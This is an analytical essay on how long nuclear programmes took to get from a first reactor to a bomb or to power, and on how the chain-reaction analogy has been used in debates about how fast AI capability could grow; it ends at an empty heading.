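The Trinity device worked on its first test, although nobody had ever caused a nuclear explosion before. If physicists could design a working bomb by calculation, it may not matter much that Chicago Pile-1 had never produced an explosion.

Good evidence supports this view. Before the small enriched-uranium reactor at Los Alamos started in May 1944, the theorists predicted its critical mass almost exactly, though they admitted that this was partly luck. The uranium bomb worked over Hiroshima without a full test beforehand. The success at Trinity was also repeatable, since a bomb of the same type worked over Nagasaki 24 days later and similar ones exploded at Bikini in 1946.

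Theory predicted the yield badly. The estimate of 10 July was too low by a factor of five or six, and the test plans assumed a yield of 100 to 10,000 tons. Theory had also been an unreliable guide to implosion. The laboratory discovered the jets in photographs, and it carried out hundreds of experiments in late 1944 and early 1945 to understand how the metal would move. Shortly before the test, Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, reviewed what was known and unknown about the bomb, and the physicist Frederick Reines left feeling "as though we didn't know anything".

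The project had also prepared for failure. It ordered a 214-ton steel vessel called Jumbo to contain the conventional explosion and save the plutonium if no chain reaction followed. The team ultimately did not use Jumbo to hold the bomb and left it on a separate tower. Oppenheimer later said, in an interview included in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *"Fat Man" Atomic Bomb*, that on 16 July it was still "a very reasonable opinion" that something essential was not in order.

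Theory was enough because the designers needed it for only part of the design. They could test the explosives, lenses and detonators repeatedly without using any plutonium. They could not rehearse the nuclear explosion, but they had measured how plutonium interacts with fast neutrons and how close various assemblies came to critical. They still had to calculate whether the compressed core would be far enough above critical to explode, and the answer was the same even if their estimate of the yield was wrong by a factor of several.

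## After 1945: how long other countries, and civil nuclear power, needed

The Soviet Union took three weeks longer than the United States to go from a first pile to a plutonium bomb, but the other countries in the table took between five and eighteen years. If the physics of the chain reaction had set the pace of the wartime programme, every country should have needed about 31 months.

| Country | First critical reactor | First explosion | Interval in days | In years |
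|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chicago Pile-1, 2 December 1942 | 16 July 1945 | 957 | 2.6 |
| Soviet Union | F-1, 25 December 1946 | 29 August 1949 | 978 | 2.7 |
| Britain | GLEEP, 15 August 1947 | 3 October 1952 | 1,876 | 5.1 |
| France | Zoé, 15 December 1948 | 13 February 1960 | 4,077 | 11.2 |
| India | Apsara, 4 August 1956 | 18 May 1974 | 6,496 | 17.8 |

The table leaves out China and Pakistan because their first bombs used enriched uranium, which does not come from a reactor. China started a Soviet-supplied research reactor in 1958 and exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The bomb's uranium-235 came from a gaseous diffusion plant, so the six years between them are little guide to how long it takes to get from a pile to a bomb. Including North Korea, whose first bomb used plutonium, would widen the range a great deal, because it started a Soviet-supplied research reactor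 in 1965 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

### The Soviet Union

According to Nagamiya, Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet project after the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945. He put it under a Special Committee headed by Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security apparatus. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, writes that the committee could demand work from any ministry and that everyone involved knew failure might mean a prison camp.

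The Soviet project was short of uranium at first. Its scientific leader, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, needed about 50 tons of pure metal for an experimental pile. In April 1945 the mines in Central Asia employed only 565 people, and donkeys and camels carried ore down from the Pamir mountains. That year a team searching occupied Germany found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from Belgium. A plant near Moscow turned this material into metal, with help from the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl. By 1949 mines in eastern Europe were supplying 979 tons of uranium a year, almost five times as much as the mines in Central Asia.

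Kurchatov's pile, F-1, was a sphere six metres across, with about 400 tons of graphite and 45 tons of uranium. It started in Moscow on 25 December 1946. By then his engineers had been designing a production reactor for nine months, so the Soviet Union, like the United States, had committed itself to production before its first pile worked.

The two countries took almost the same total time, but the stages differed in length. The Soviet project went from F-1 to a production reactor in 533 days, compared with 664 for the Manhattan Project, without building an intermediate pile like X-10. It then took 445 days to get from the production reactor to an explosion, compared with 293 for the Manhattan Project.

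Plutonium production took up much of that second stage. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the reactor and its chemical plants at Chelyabinsk-40 in the Urals. The reactor reached its design power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948. At that power it could make enough plutonium for a bomb in ten to twelve weeks, but it kept breaking down. The Nuclear Museum dates the reactor's first satisfactory operation to the autumn, and engineers shut it down for major repairs from January to March 1949.

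About 0.01 per cent of the irradiated uranium had become plutonium, so extracting 6 kilograms meant dissolving some 60 tons of uranium. By Shamberg's figures, that took about 700 tons of nitric acid. The metallurgists produced their first piece of plutonium, weighing 8.7 grams, on 14 April 1949. They finished the two hemispheres for the bomb in early August, and the test followed on 29 August.

### What espionage contributed

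Spies gave the Soviet project designs for both a reactor and a bomb. The reactor was Hanford's 305 test pile, and according to Reed nobody knows how its plans reached Moscow. The Soviet reactor, F-1, was not an exact copy, since the 305 pile's core was cubic and F-1's was not. The bomb design came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. *Early steps in the Cold War*, a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, calls his information a tremendous advantage. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria insisted that the first Soviet bomb exactly copy the American implosion design.

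Participants disagreed about how much this mattered. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence officers, not physicists, were responsible for the bomb. Yulii Khariton was the chief designer of the Soviet weapons, so he had a stake in the dispute, as did the former officers he was answering.

Espionage probably kept the Soviet interval between first reactor and first bomb test from growing much longer, but did not make it shorter than the American one. Los Alamos had spent most of the last year before Trinity developing implosion, and without Klaus Fuchs's information the Soviet designers might still have been working on it when their plutonium arrived. With his information, they had a design they knew would work, and they tested the bomb less than four weeks after the plutonium hemispheres were ready. But stolen drawings could not supply uranium metal,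 pure graphite or a separation plant.

### Britain, France and India

Britain already had much of the knowledge that the Soviet Union obtained by spying. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb. Britain still took almost twice as long as the Soviet Union, so knowing how to build a bomb was not enough to make the interval short.

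Britain had less money to spend and gave the project less priority. On 8 January 1947, after the United States had stopped sharing nuclear technology, a cabinet committee decided to build a bomb. The government ran the work as a civil project and paid the staff ordinary civil service salaries. Britain's first reactor, GLEEP, stood in an aircraft hangar at Harwell and was designed for only 100 kilowatts. The first production pile, at Windscale on the north-west coast, started in October 1950.

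In France the decision to build a bomb came late. Lew Kowarski, who had fled to England in 1940 and later worked in Canada, returned to manage the construction of Zoé, a heavy-water reactor near Paris. Even at the 150 kilowatts it reached by 1953, Zoé would have needed more than a century to make the plutonium for one bomb. In 1952 France decided to build larger reactors to produce plutonium, but it had not yet decided to make a bomb. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France authorised secret work on a weapon only in December 1954, six years after Zoé started.

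India's first reactor, Apsara, was a small research reactor that used enriched fuel from Britain, and it was not a step towards plutonium. The plutonium for the 1974 test came from CIRUS, a 40-megawatt reactor from Canada that started in July 1960. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved building a test device in 1972, India already had the reactor and a separation plant, and it needed less than two more years.

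The next table shows the time taken by the same five programmes, measured from two other starting points. The decision dates are approximate because governments usually committed themselves in several steps.

| Country | Decision to pursue a bomb | Months from decision to explosion | First production reactor | Months from that reactor to explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1942 | 42 | September 1944 | 10 |
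| Soviet Union | August 1945 | 48 | June 1948 | 15 |
| Britain | January 1947 | 69 | October 1950 | 24 |
| France | December 1954 | 62 | January 1956 | 49 |
| India | 1972 | about 20 | July 1960 | 166 |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which have the shortest intervals in the first table, decided to build a bomb before they had a working reactor. France and India had reactors for years before they decided. By then, more than half of France's interval and most of India's had passed.

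The intervals for the first four countries are much closer together when counted from the decision than from the first reactor. The longest is 1.6 times the shortest, compared with more than four times. Counting from the decision makes France look slightly faster than it was, because its production reactors were already under way. The comparison still suggests that a determined industrial state needed roughly three and a half to six years, and that the date of its first pile is little help in predicting when it would have a bomb.

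Knowledge that a bomb was possible cannot explain the remaining differences, because every government had it after August 1945. The Smyth Report also described which methods had worked. No later programme went from first reactor to first bomb test in less than the Americans' 31 months, although the Americans had started without knowing whether a bomb would work.

### Countries with reactors and no bomb

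Canada was the second country to run a reactor, and it never built a bomb. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (Andrews, Andrews and Mason, 2021) traces its work to March 1940, when George Laurence began a pile experiment in Ottawa with about ten tons of coke and half a ton of uranium oxide. Reed adds that Laurence packed the oxide in paper coffee bags and reached a k of about 0.9.

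Canada's first working reactor grew out of French research. In June 1940 Hans Halban and Kowarski escaped from Bordeaux to England with 185 litres of heavy water, almost the world's entire supply. Halban took it to a new British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal in the autumn of 1942. The laboratory nearly collapsed that December, when the United States ended almost all cooperation outside isotope separation. Fermi's graphite reactor, Chicago Pile-1, had just worked, so the Americans had less need of heavy-water research.

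Cooperation resumed in 1944, when Groves agreed to a Canadian heavy-water reactor, although both sides knew it would come too late for the war. A small test reactor, ZEEP, became critical on 5 September 1945. The main reactor, NRX, followed in July 1947 (Andrews and colleagues wrongly give 1946). It was planned to produce 10 megawatts and 7 grams of plutonium a day, which would be enough plutonium for a bomb in under two and a half years. Canadian chemists began to extract plutonium in August 1949, the same month as the first Soviet test.

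Canada had uranium mines, a suitable reactor (NRX), a way to separate plutonium and close ties to the Manhattan Project, but its government did not want a bomb. In December 1945 the minister responsible, C. D. Howe, told Parliament that Canada had no intention of making one. India made the plutonium for its test in CIRUS, a reactor based on NRX, so much the same design led to a bomb there but not in Canada.

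Sweden came closer to building a bomb. It started a heavy-water reactor under Stockholm in 1954 and studied nuclear weapons for more than a decade, but gave up the idea and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

### Germany

Germany began as early as any other country but never built a critical reactor. In April 1939 two groups of scientists separately told the government about the possibilities of fission. By the end of September the Army had a research programme, with Werner Heisenberg working on the theory of chain reactions.

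The usual explanation for the German failure, which Reed repeats, is a mistake about graphite. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how far slow neutrons travel through a sphere of graphite before it absorbs them. He found a distance of about 35 centimetres, compared with about 50 for pure graphite, and concluded that carbon was unsuitable as a moderator. German physicists then relied on heavy water.

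In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) argue that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. It came from Siemens and was probably the purest that German industry made in quantity, but it contained about 7 parts per million of boron. Their simulation of his experiment with modern data gave a capture cross-section (a measure of how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons) of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the best graphite in Chicago Pile-1 and about 3.2 for pure carbon.

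Bothe's own figure, 9.2 millibarns, was a fifth too high because he, like Fermi, used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. He also attributed most of the absorption to the carbon instead of the boron. He had burned some graphite and measured how strongly the ash absorbed neutrons, without knowing that boron escapes during burning. Fermi made the same test in the same month and was equally puzzled by how little the ash absorbed. Szilard suspected the reason, but an American graphite manufacturer dismissed his suggestion.

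The Americans overcame the problem of boron in graphite mainly because they had better raw material. A Pennsylvania refinery produced petroleum coke with unusually little boron, which accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in the graphite. The rest came from hotter furnaces. The physicist Norman Hilberry could offer the manufacturer the highest wartime priority, and an official told him, "you just stopped the entire graphite business". Siemens had used imported American coke until January 1940, then had to use worse coke made from coal. Germany was also short of coke for steel. In February 1942 a German Army review acknowledged the boron but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make.

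This evidence clears Bothe of much of the blame, because a correct measurement in 1941 would not by itself have given Germany a graphite pile. Germany might have been able to make suitable graphite, but nobody there gave the work anything like the priority it had in the United States.

Heavy water was a sound alternative, and the American reactor CP-3 needed only about 6.3 tonnes of it and less than 3 tonnes of uranium. Germany never had enough heavy water. Its supply came from a plant in Norway that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly attacked. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, price and patent disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben delayed a replacement plant in Germany.

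The programme also lost its military backing. In December 1941, with the army stalled outside Moscow, officials told the institutes that only work that was certain to have a use in the near future was justified. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved a few construction projects, including a bunker for a large pile in Berlin.

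Two groups went on competing for the small supply of materials. Kurt Diebner's group hung cubes of uranium in heavy water and by late 1943 had the best results in Germany. Heisenberg's group kept using plates until late 1944, then changed to Diebner's cubes for its last pile, B-VIII.

The group assembled B-VIII in early 1945 in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, southern Germany. It contained 664 cubes with a total weight of about 1.5 tons, and 1.5 tons of heavy water. The neutron count rose as the tank filled, but the pile did not become critical, and the physicists estimated that it would have to be 50% larger. Reed reports a 2009 analysis by Italian engineers that put the pile's k at about 0.85. The cubes were only 5 to 8 centimetres apart, too close for the heavy water between them to slow the neutrons enough.

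That k is for the pile as built and accounts for the neutrons that leaked out, so the fair comparison is with Fermi's eighteenth exponential pile, whose k was roughly 0.8 with leakage. By this measure, the Germans in April 1945 were about where Fermi's group had been in the autumn of 1942, but Fermi's group was about to receive hundreds of tons of graphite and uranium. American troops captured Haigerloch on 23 April.

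### From the pile to electricity

The people who planned the Manhattan Project expected piles to produce useful power as well as plutonium. Compton's committee had even expected nuclear-powered ships at least as soon as a bomb. The first such ship, the American submarine *Nautilus*, did not sail under nuclear power until January 1955, nine and a half years after Trinity.

Generating electricity took about as long. On 20 December 1951, nine years after Chicago Pile-1, the EBR-I reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs. Walter Zinn, who had led one of Fermi's construction crews, designed it. The Soviet station at Obninsk began supplying about 5 megawatts to a grid in June 1954. Calder Hall in England followed in August 1956. It was much larger, but its main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. Shippingport in Pennsylvania, a full-scale station built for civil use, became critical on 2 December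 1957, fifteen years to the day after Chicago Pile-1, and produced electricity later that month.

Civil nuclear power took longer because a power station needed a much hotter coolant than the Hanford piles used, and fuel and metal parts that could survive in it for long periods. The Hanford piles gave off plenty of heat in 1945, but the river water that cooled them stayed below boiling point, too cool to drive a steam turbine. Nuclear power also had to compete with coal. A government that wanted a bomb would pay almost anything for plutonium, but a customer who wanted electricity could buy it from an ordinary power station. In 1973, 31 years after Chicago Pile-1 first ran, nuclear reactors supplied only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

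### A small and selected sample

More than fifty countries have operated a nuclear reactor, and eight have set off a nuclear explosion. The table of intervals includes only countries that wanted a plutonium bomb and finished one. Canada never wanted one and Sweden gave up trying to build one, so neither has an interval. Any average of the five figures therefore makes the step from reactor to bomb look faster and more certain than it was.

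The two shortest intervals are also not independent. Soviet scientists copied American designs that they knew worked, so their time does not show that a second country could have matched the American one from scratch. It does show that an interval of under three years did not require American wealth or an ongoing world war. Both governments had already decided to build a bomb and begun work on production before their first pile ran, and both put the project ahead of almost everything else. Where a government had not decided to build a bomb, a reactor could run for years without leading to one, and in most countries it never did.

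## 1950 to 2022: the pile in arguments about how fast machine intelligence would grow

In October 1950, the month Britain started its first production pile at Windscale, the mathematician Alan Turing compared the human mind to a pile. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, was replying to the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He traced the objection to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computing engine in the 1840s. Later writers instead used the pile to argue about how fast and how suddenly machine intelligence might grow.

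### Turing's subcritical minds

Turing imagined injecting an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He compared the idea to a neutron entering a pile below critical size, where the disturbance it causes dies away. In a large enough pile, he wrote, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one of them prompts on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion were supercritical and could turn a single idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?"

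The arithmetic of piles applies directly to ideas. If each idea prompts an average of k further ideas, a suggestion leads to a total of two ideas, including itself, in a mind with a k of 0.5, and to a hundred in a mind with a k of 0.99. A mind just below the threshold of k = 1 would therefore already be far more productive than most.

Turing needed little of the physics to answer Lovelace. His simile only had to explain how a machine that follows fixed rules could produce much more than its operators put in. It does not involve a machine that improves itself. In the simile, k is a property of the mind, and ideas do not change it, just as neutrons do not add graphite to a pile.

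Turing based his estimate of how soon a machine might pass as human in conversation on the labour of programming it, not on the pile. He expected the program to need at most about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years. He also warned readers that the pile simile and the paragraph after it were "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

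### Slow research and a fast reaction

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement.

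*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) connected Good's idea to the history of the pile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation in California, had a draft of the chapter dated 31 August 2006. He was answering people who took decades of slow AI research as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could happen.

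Yudkowsky's example begins in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists then needed hours or weeks of work to split a handful of nuclei. (Yudkowsky writes of fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938, and Rutherford meant breaking up atoms by bombarding them with particles.) Nine years later Fermi's pile was splitting 16 billion nuclei a second. Yudkowsky concluded that judging the speed of a future AI by the speed of AI research is like judging the speed of nuclear reactions by the speed of physics research. People build the device at human speed, but the speed of the process inside it depends on neutrons or transistors.

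Yudkowsky also argued from the pile's threshold that steady work on AI might bring little visible change until each self-improvement led on average to slightly more than one other. Fermi's crews had added layers at a steady pace, but the pile's behaviour changed completely when k passed 1. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, compares a k of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. It adds that students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had expected 57 layers to behave much like 56. Yudkowsky called the analogy to self-improving AI "inexact".

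Crossing the critical point was dangerous only if people ignored the pile's growth, because delayed neutrons kept that growth slow. With 57 layers and every cadmium strip out, the pile would have needed about 21 doublings to climb from half a watt to a megawatt. At a megawatt, judging by the radiation that Fermi's team measured at 200 watts, a person standing beside it would have received a lethal dose in about two minutes. But the doublings would have taken at least twenty minutes, ample time for someone reading a neutron counter to push in a strip. The post gives the pile's doubling time as two minutes, about twice the true figure.

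Recklessness would have been more dangerous a few layers later. The last layer raised k by about 0.0006. If each further layer had added as much, prompt neutrons alone could have sustained the reaction after about ten more layers. The most cautious estimates had called for a pile nearly twenty layers taller than the one Fermi stopped at. So there were two thresholds, and people could work safely between them. The existence of a threshold does not show whether self-improving AI would have a similar margin.

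### What the analogy assumes

Yudkowsky's claim that slow research does not imply a slow AI concerns the reaction, and it is sound. Fermi's group spent nearly four years on a pile that then doubled its output every minute. The claim rebuts one bad inference, however, and does not show that an AI would improve quickly. That conclusion needs several more premises:

- An AI's improvements to itself must lead to more than one further improvement on average, and must go on doing so after the easy ones run out.
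- Each round must be short.
- Nothing outside the loop, such as the supply of chips or the length of an experiment, may hold it up.

The conclusion that the growth would also be dangerous depends on a further assumption, that people would fail to notice the threshold or fail to stop the process after it.

At half a watt, Chicago Pile-1 used up almost none of its uranium, so its k stayed practically constant. Hanford's B Reactor ran at a much higher power, and within two days the xenon it produced had stopped the reaction. People got it running again by adding uranium. A chain reaction can therefore produce something that pushes k back below 1, and this may happen only at a scale that nobody has tried. The Hanford episode doesn't support either side by itself, but it shows that a k measured in a small system may not hold in a large one.

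The length of a round matters as much as k. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the same forum, objects that the pile offers little insight into how long self-improvement would take. With the pile's k of 1.0006, the rate of improvement doubles about every 1,155 rounds, which would take 96 years if an AI needed a month to turn one improvement into the next, or 48 days if it needed an hour. An AI past the threshold could improve at either speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of a round, or generation time, a neglected parameter, and shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

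There is also a mismatch between the pile and self-improvement. A pile has two separate quantities, the number of neutrons and the arrangement of uranium and graphite. The arrangement fixes k, and only the neutrons multiply. A self-improving AI would change its own arrangement, so its k would not stay fixed. A better model has a single quantity, the machine's intelligence I, whose growth depends on its present level:

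dI/dt = f(I)

How intelligence grows then depends on f. If f is proportional to I, intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If f is proportional to I², intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. A post published by Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) considers the case in which f is proportional to the logarithm of I. Intelligence then grows with time T roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Its author, a computer scientist, finds it very plausible that designing machines brings diminishing returns, as playing chess does, and therefore rejects Good's claim that self-improvement would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. None of these three curves has a sharp threshold like the pile's. One would appear only if the gains from self-improvement had to overcome some kind of loss, as neutrons from fission have to make up for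 those that escape.

Yudkowsky (2013) later took the same approach in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which posed the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more capable a machine becomes by applying its abilities to improving itself. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky had listed the usual historical comparisons and concluded that they contradicted one another.

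One of his examples in that paper shows what he thought forecasts based on past trends left out. Engineers had been doubling the density of transistors about every eighteen months. If minds ran a million times as fast as human ones, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds, and if the doubling time shrank in proportion, the next doubling would take 47 seconds instead of eighteen months. Astral Codex Ten adds that at such speeds other inputs would limit the pace.

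In the Manhattan Project, the speed of the chain reaction stayed separate from the speed of the programme throughout, because people did all the design work. Yudkowsky's argument, by contrast, depends on the two merging, with machines taking over the programme that produces better machines. If that happened, slow progress by human researchers would indeed be a poor guide to how fast machine intelligence would grow.

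The work at Hanford suggests that faster thinking could shorten only part of such a programme. Better or quicker engineers might have worked out how to can the uranium slugs in less than a year, or calculated the effect of xenon in advance. But a pile at 250 megawatts still needed about a month to make the plutonium for one bomb, and the irradiated uranium had to lose much of its radioactivity before anyone could process it. An AI that improved itself only by rewriting software would meet fewer delays of this kind than one that needed new factories, but the history of the pile is not evidence about which kind to expect.

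### The jump in explosive power

Participants in the debate also cite the enormous gap between the first atomic bomb and the best explosive before it. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) measures that gap. AI Impacts is a research project that collects historical evidence about how AI might develop. It looks for discontinuities, which are jumps in a measure of performance that equal many years of progress at the earlier rate.

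For explosives, the measure was the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT that would give the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. According to Grace, the factor had doubled less than twice in the 1,100 years since gunpowder, or about once every 600 years. The first nuclear weapons brought more than eleven doublings at once, equal to well over 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The case study puts the jump at about 7,000 years, using "Fat Man", the Nagasaki bomb.

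The number depends on the trend drawn through a few data points. AI Impacts reports that the jump still comes to more than 3,000 years if the trend is linear or leaves out early gunpowder. The comparison also understates the gain a little, because it counts the whole weight of the bomb but only the weight of the explosive in conventional weapons.

By early 2015 Grace had found nothing close to the nuclear case. The next most interesting was high-temperature superconductivity, where a new class of materials brought about 150 years of progress in 1986. The project kept searching and, according to Discover magazine, offered rewards of $50 to $500 for examples. AI Impacts last substantially updated its wider survey in April 2020, when it listed ten events that had each brought more than a century of progress on some measure. They include a bridge, a long-range gun and the first transatlantic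 telegraph cable. Large jumps are uncommon even in a collection that people built by looking for them, and most are far smaller than the nuclear one.

Katja Grace, who led this research, did not think the nuclear jump was strong evidence about AI. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) replied to Yudkowsky's use of the pile by distinguishing two kinds of abrupt change. The first occurs within a single pile, which goes from nearly inert to highly reactive when it passes its critical size. Yudkowsky compared this change to recursive self-improvement. The second was the leap in the power of explosives, which came from the switch from chemical to nuclear reactions. Both kinds of explosive rely on chain reactions, but nuclear reactions release vastly more energy, and there is no natural energy source in between. Grace saw no obvious counterpart to this in AI.

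She also considered whether the critical mass might explain the leap, since it rules out very small bombs. She answered that nobody knew concentrating uranium mattered until fission was discovered, less than seven years before Trinity. Even if nuclear explosives had improved gradually over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

Grace is right that the energy of nuclear reactions made such a leap possible, but the chain reaction mattered more than she allows. By Reed's estimate, a uranium bomb whose chain reaction stopped fifteen generations early would release less energy than a ton of TNT. The first bombs weighed several tons, so such a bomb would have been less powerful than its own weight in TNT. Weak nuclear explosions are possible, but only a narrow range of designs would produce them, and they use nearly as much precious material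 as strong ones, so nobody had a reason to begin with one. The energy of fission determined the size of the leap, and the way the chain reaction grows explains why designers did not work up to it in small steps.

Grace's figures also show that the first bomb was far from the limit. It was about 4,500 times as effective as TNT by weight, while a kilogram of plutonium that fissions completely releases as much energy as 18 million kilograms of TNT. By 1960, the hydrogen bomb had raised the factor to 5 million, another ten doublings in fifteen years. The leap of 1945 began a period of very fast improvement in which each weapon did build on less effective ones.

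### Does AI have a new source of power?

Grace's objection came up again in September 2021, in a written discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Rob Bensinger, who sided with Yudkowsky, imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that totally new physics would one day allow bombs that could destroy cities. He argued that they should estimate how destructive such a bomb would be by thinking about the new physics, because they would learn almost nothing from the past growth of boats and buildings.

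Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, preferred to start with a base rate. If one technology in twenty had brought a sudden jump, he would give a new technology about a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and raise that only if he learned something specific about it. "Entirely new physics" would be a good reason to raise it for bombs. He saw no equivalent for AI, since general intelligence might be existing AI on a larger scale. Bensinger replied that he was reasoning from the example of human beings, not mysterious physics. Humans learned particle physics and biochemistry although evolution had not prepared them for either, so a machine with the same kind of generality might also bring large and sudden effects.

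The history supports Bensinger on method. Within weeks of the discovery of fission, physicists knew roughly how much energy each fission released, and in 1940 Frisch and Peierls could forecast a bomb of unprecedented power without using any trend in explosives. Extrapolating from gunpowder and TNT would have misled them badly. But they could reason from a measured quantity. The human example shows only that general intelligence can have large effects, not how much more capable a machine would become by acquiring it, or how quickly. Without a figure for this, Shah's low starting estimate is reasonable, though the 5 per cent was only an illustration.

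### Power per dollar

Explosive power per kilogram is also only one measure. AI Impacts roughly estimated the cost of a given amount of explosive energy, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
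| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

On this measure, the first atomic bombs were no improvement. The evidence is weak. The figure for the cost of making one more bomb comes from Charles Sweeney, the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, who remembered telling an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The prices for conventional explosives cover only the explosive material, not the casing or the fuse. Still, no plausible correction would make the first bombs thousands of times more cost-effective than TNT.

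Some theories of gradual progress apply more strongly to cost than to weight, because buyers care about what they get for their money and engineers work on what buyers will pay for. A jump in energy per kilogram without a jump in energy per dollar is therefore less of a problem for these theories than the figure of 7,000 years suggests.

Commenters on a 2018 post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, disagreed about which measure to use. One objected that tons of TNT and dollars are not interchangeable in war. Conventional bombing campaigns had delivered more destructive power than the two atomic bombs, but each atomic bomb needed only one aircraft to reach its target. He suggested measuring how long it takes to destroy a target.

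The post had proposed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a country a decisive advantage, and that any other technology would need a longer lead. Others replied that the United States had such a lead, from July 1945 to August 1949, and did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. They pointed to slow, vulnerable bombers and to an arsenal of fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948. The original author thought that the advantage had been real and that the Americans had chosen not to use it.

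The weapon's power arrived in a fraction of a second at Trinity, but its effect on the world came more slowly, because it depended on how many bombs and aircraft a country's programme could produce. One commenter thought this made nuclear weapons a poor model for AI, since anyone with the code can copy software at almost no cost. The difference is real, but it makes the nuclear case less reassuring as a guide to AI, because a powerful new system could have its effects sooner without a production bottleneck.

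### Whether a weaker version comes first

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, would be gradual. He reasoned that a worse version of something usually comes before a good one because it is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would itself have a large effect. The world would therefore change radically before the most powerful systems existed. Christiano thought that history supported this pattern well, and he named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

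Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that statements like Christiano's were often true, but not in the way people imagined. He wrote that there had been an almost critical pile before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier," which gave the world no useful warning and no time to adapt.

This is an accurate description of 2 December 1942. The pile passed from just below critical to just above it within minutes, and before that it had no practical use as a source of power or plutonium. But the lesson Yudkowsky drew does not fit the record on two points.

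Subcritical piles had existed since the summer of 1941, and Fermi's group used them to predict when the full pile would become critical. The work was secret, so outsiders knew nothing of it. The people in the squash court had more than a year of warning, and they could interpret it because they knew from theory what to measure.

The critical pile was hardly more useful than the subcritical pile of an hour earlier, since it still made almost no power or plutonium. The weaker reactors that mattered came after the pile went critical. X-10 ran at a few megawatts for more than a year before Hanford's plutonium reached Los Alamos, and tests on its few hundred grams of plutonium showed researchers the problem that made them abandon the plutonium gun. The sequence of reactors looks much as Christiano would expect, because each was worse than the next and helped people build it. But his argument applies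 fully only if the worse version also changes the world outside the laboratory, and X-10 did not.

The bomb is the harder case for his argument. The closest thing to a weak bomb was the Dragon machine at Los Alamos, whose strongest burst warmed its uranium by six degrees. It was valuable to physicists but had no military use. The project had spent most of its money before it set off its first nuclear explosion.

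In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky told Christiano and colleagues that Christiano's position depended on more than powerful technologies taking a great deal of work. Progress also had to be smooth, with no large thresholds, so that a tenth of the eventual investment would already buy large benefits. This was false for the bomb, since a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget would have bought unfinished factories.

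Christiano's general point holds up against this better than his critics suggest. He expected gradual change because making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and because large rewards attract many people to the work early. The bomb fits the first reason, since it took one of the largest industrial efforts in history. It doesn't fit the second, because the decisive discovery was less than seven years old and a government at war paid for the whole effort in secret, without needing to sell anything along the way. An AI company that has to earn revenue from each model is in a very different position from the Manhattan Project, though a secret state project would be more like it.

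### Chimpanzees and humans

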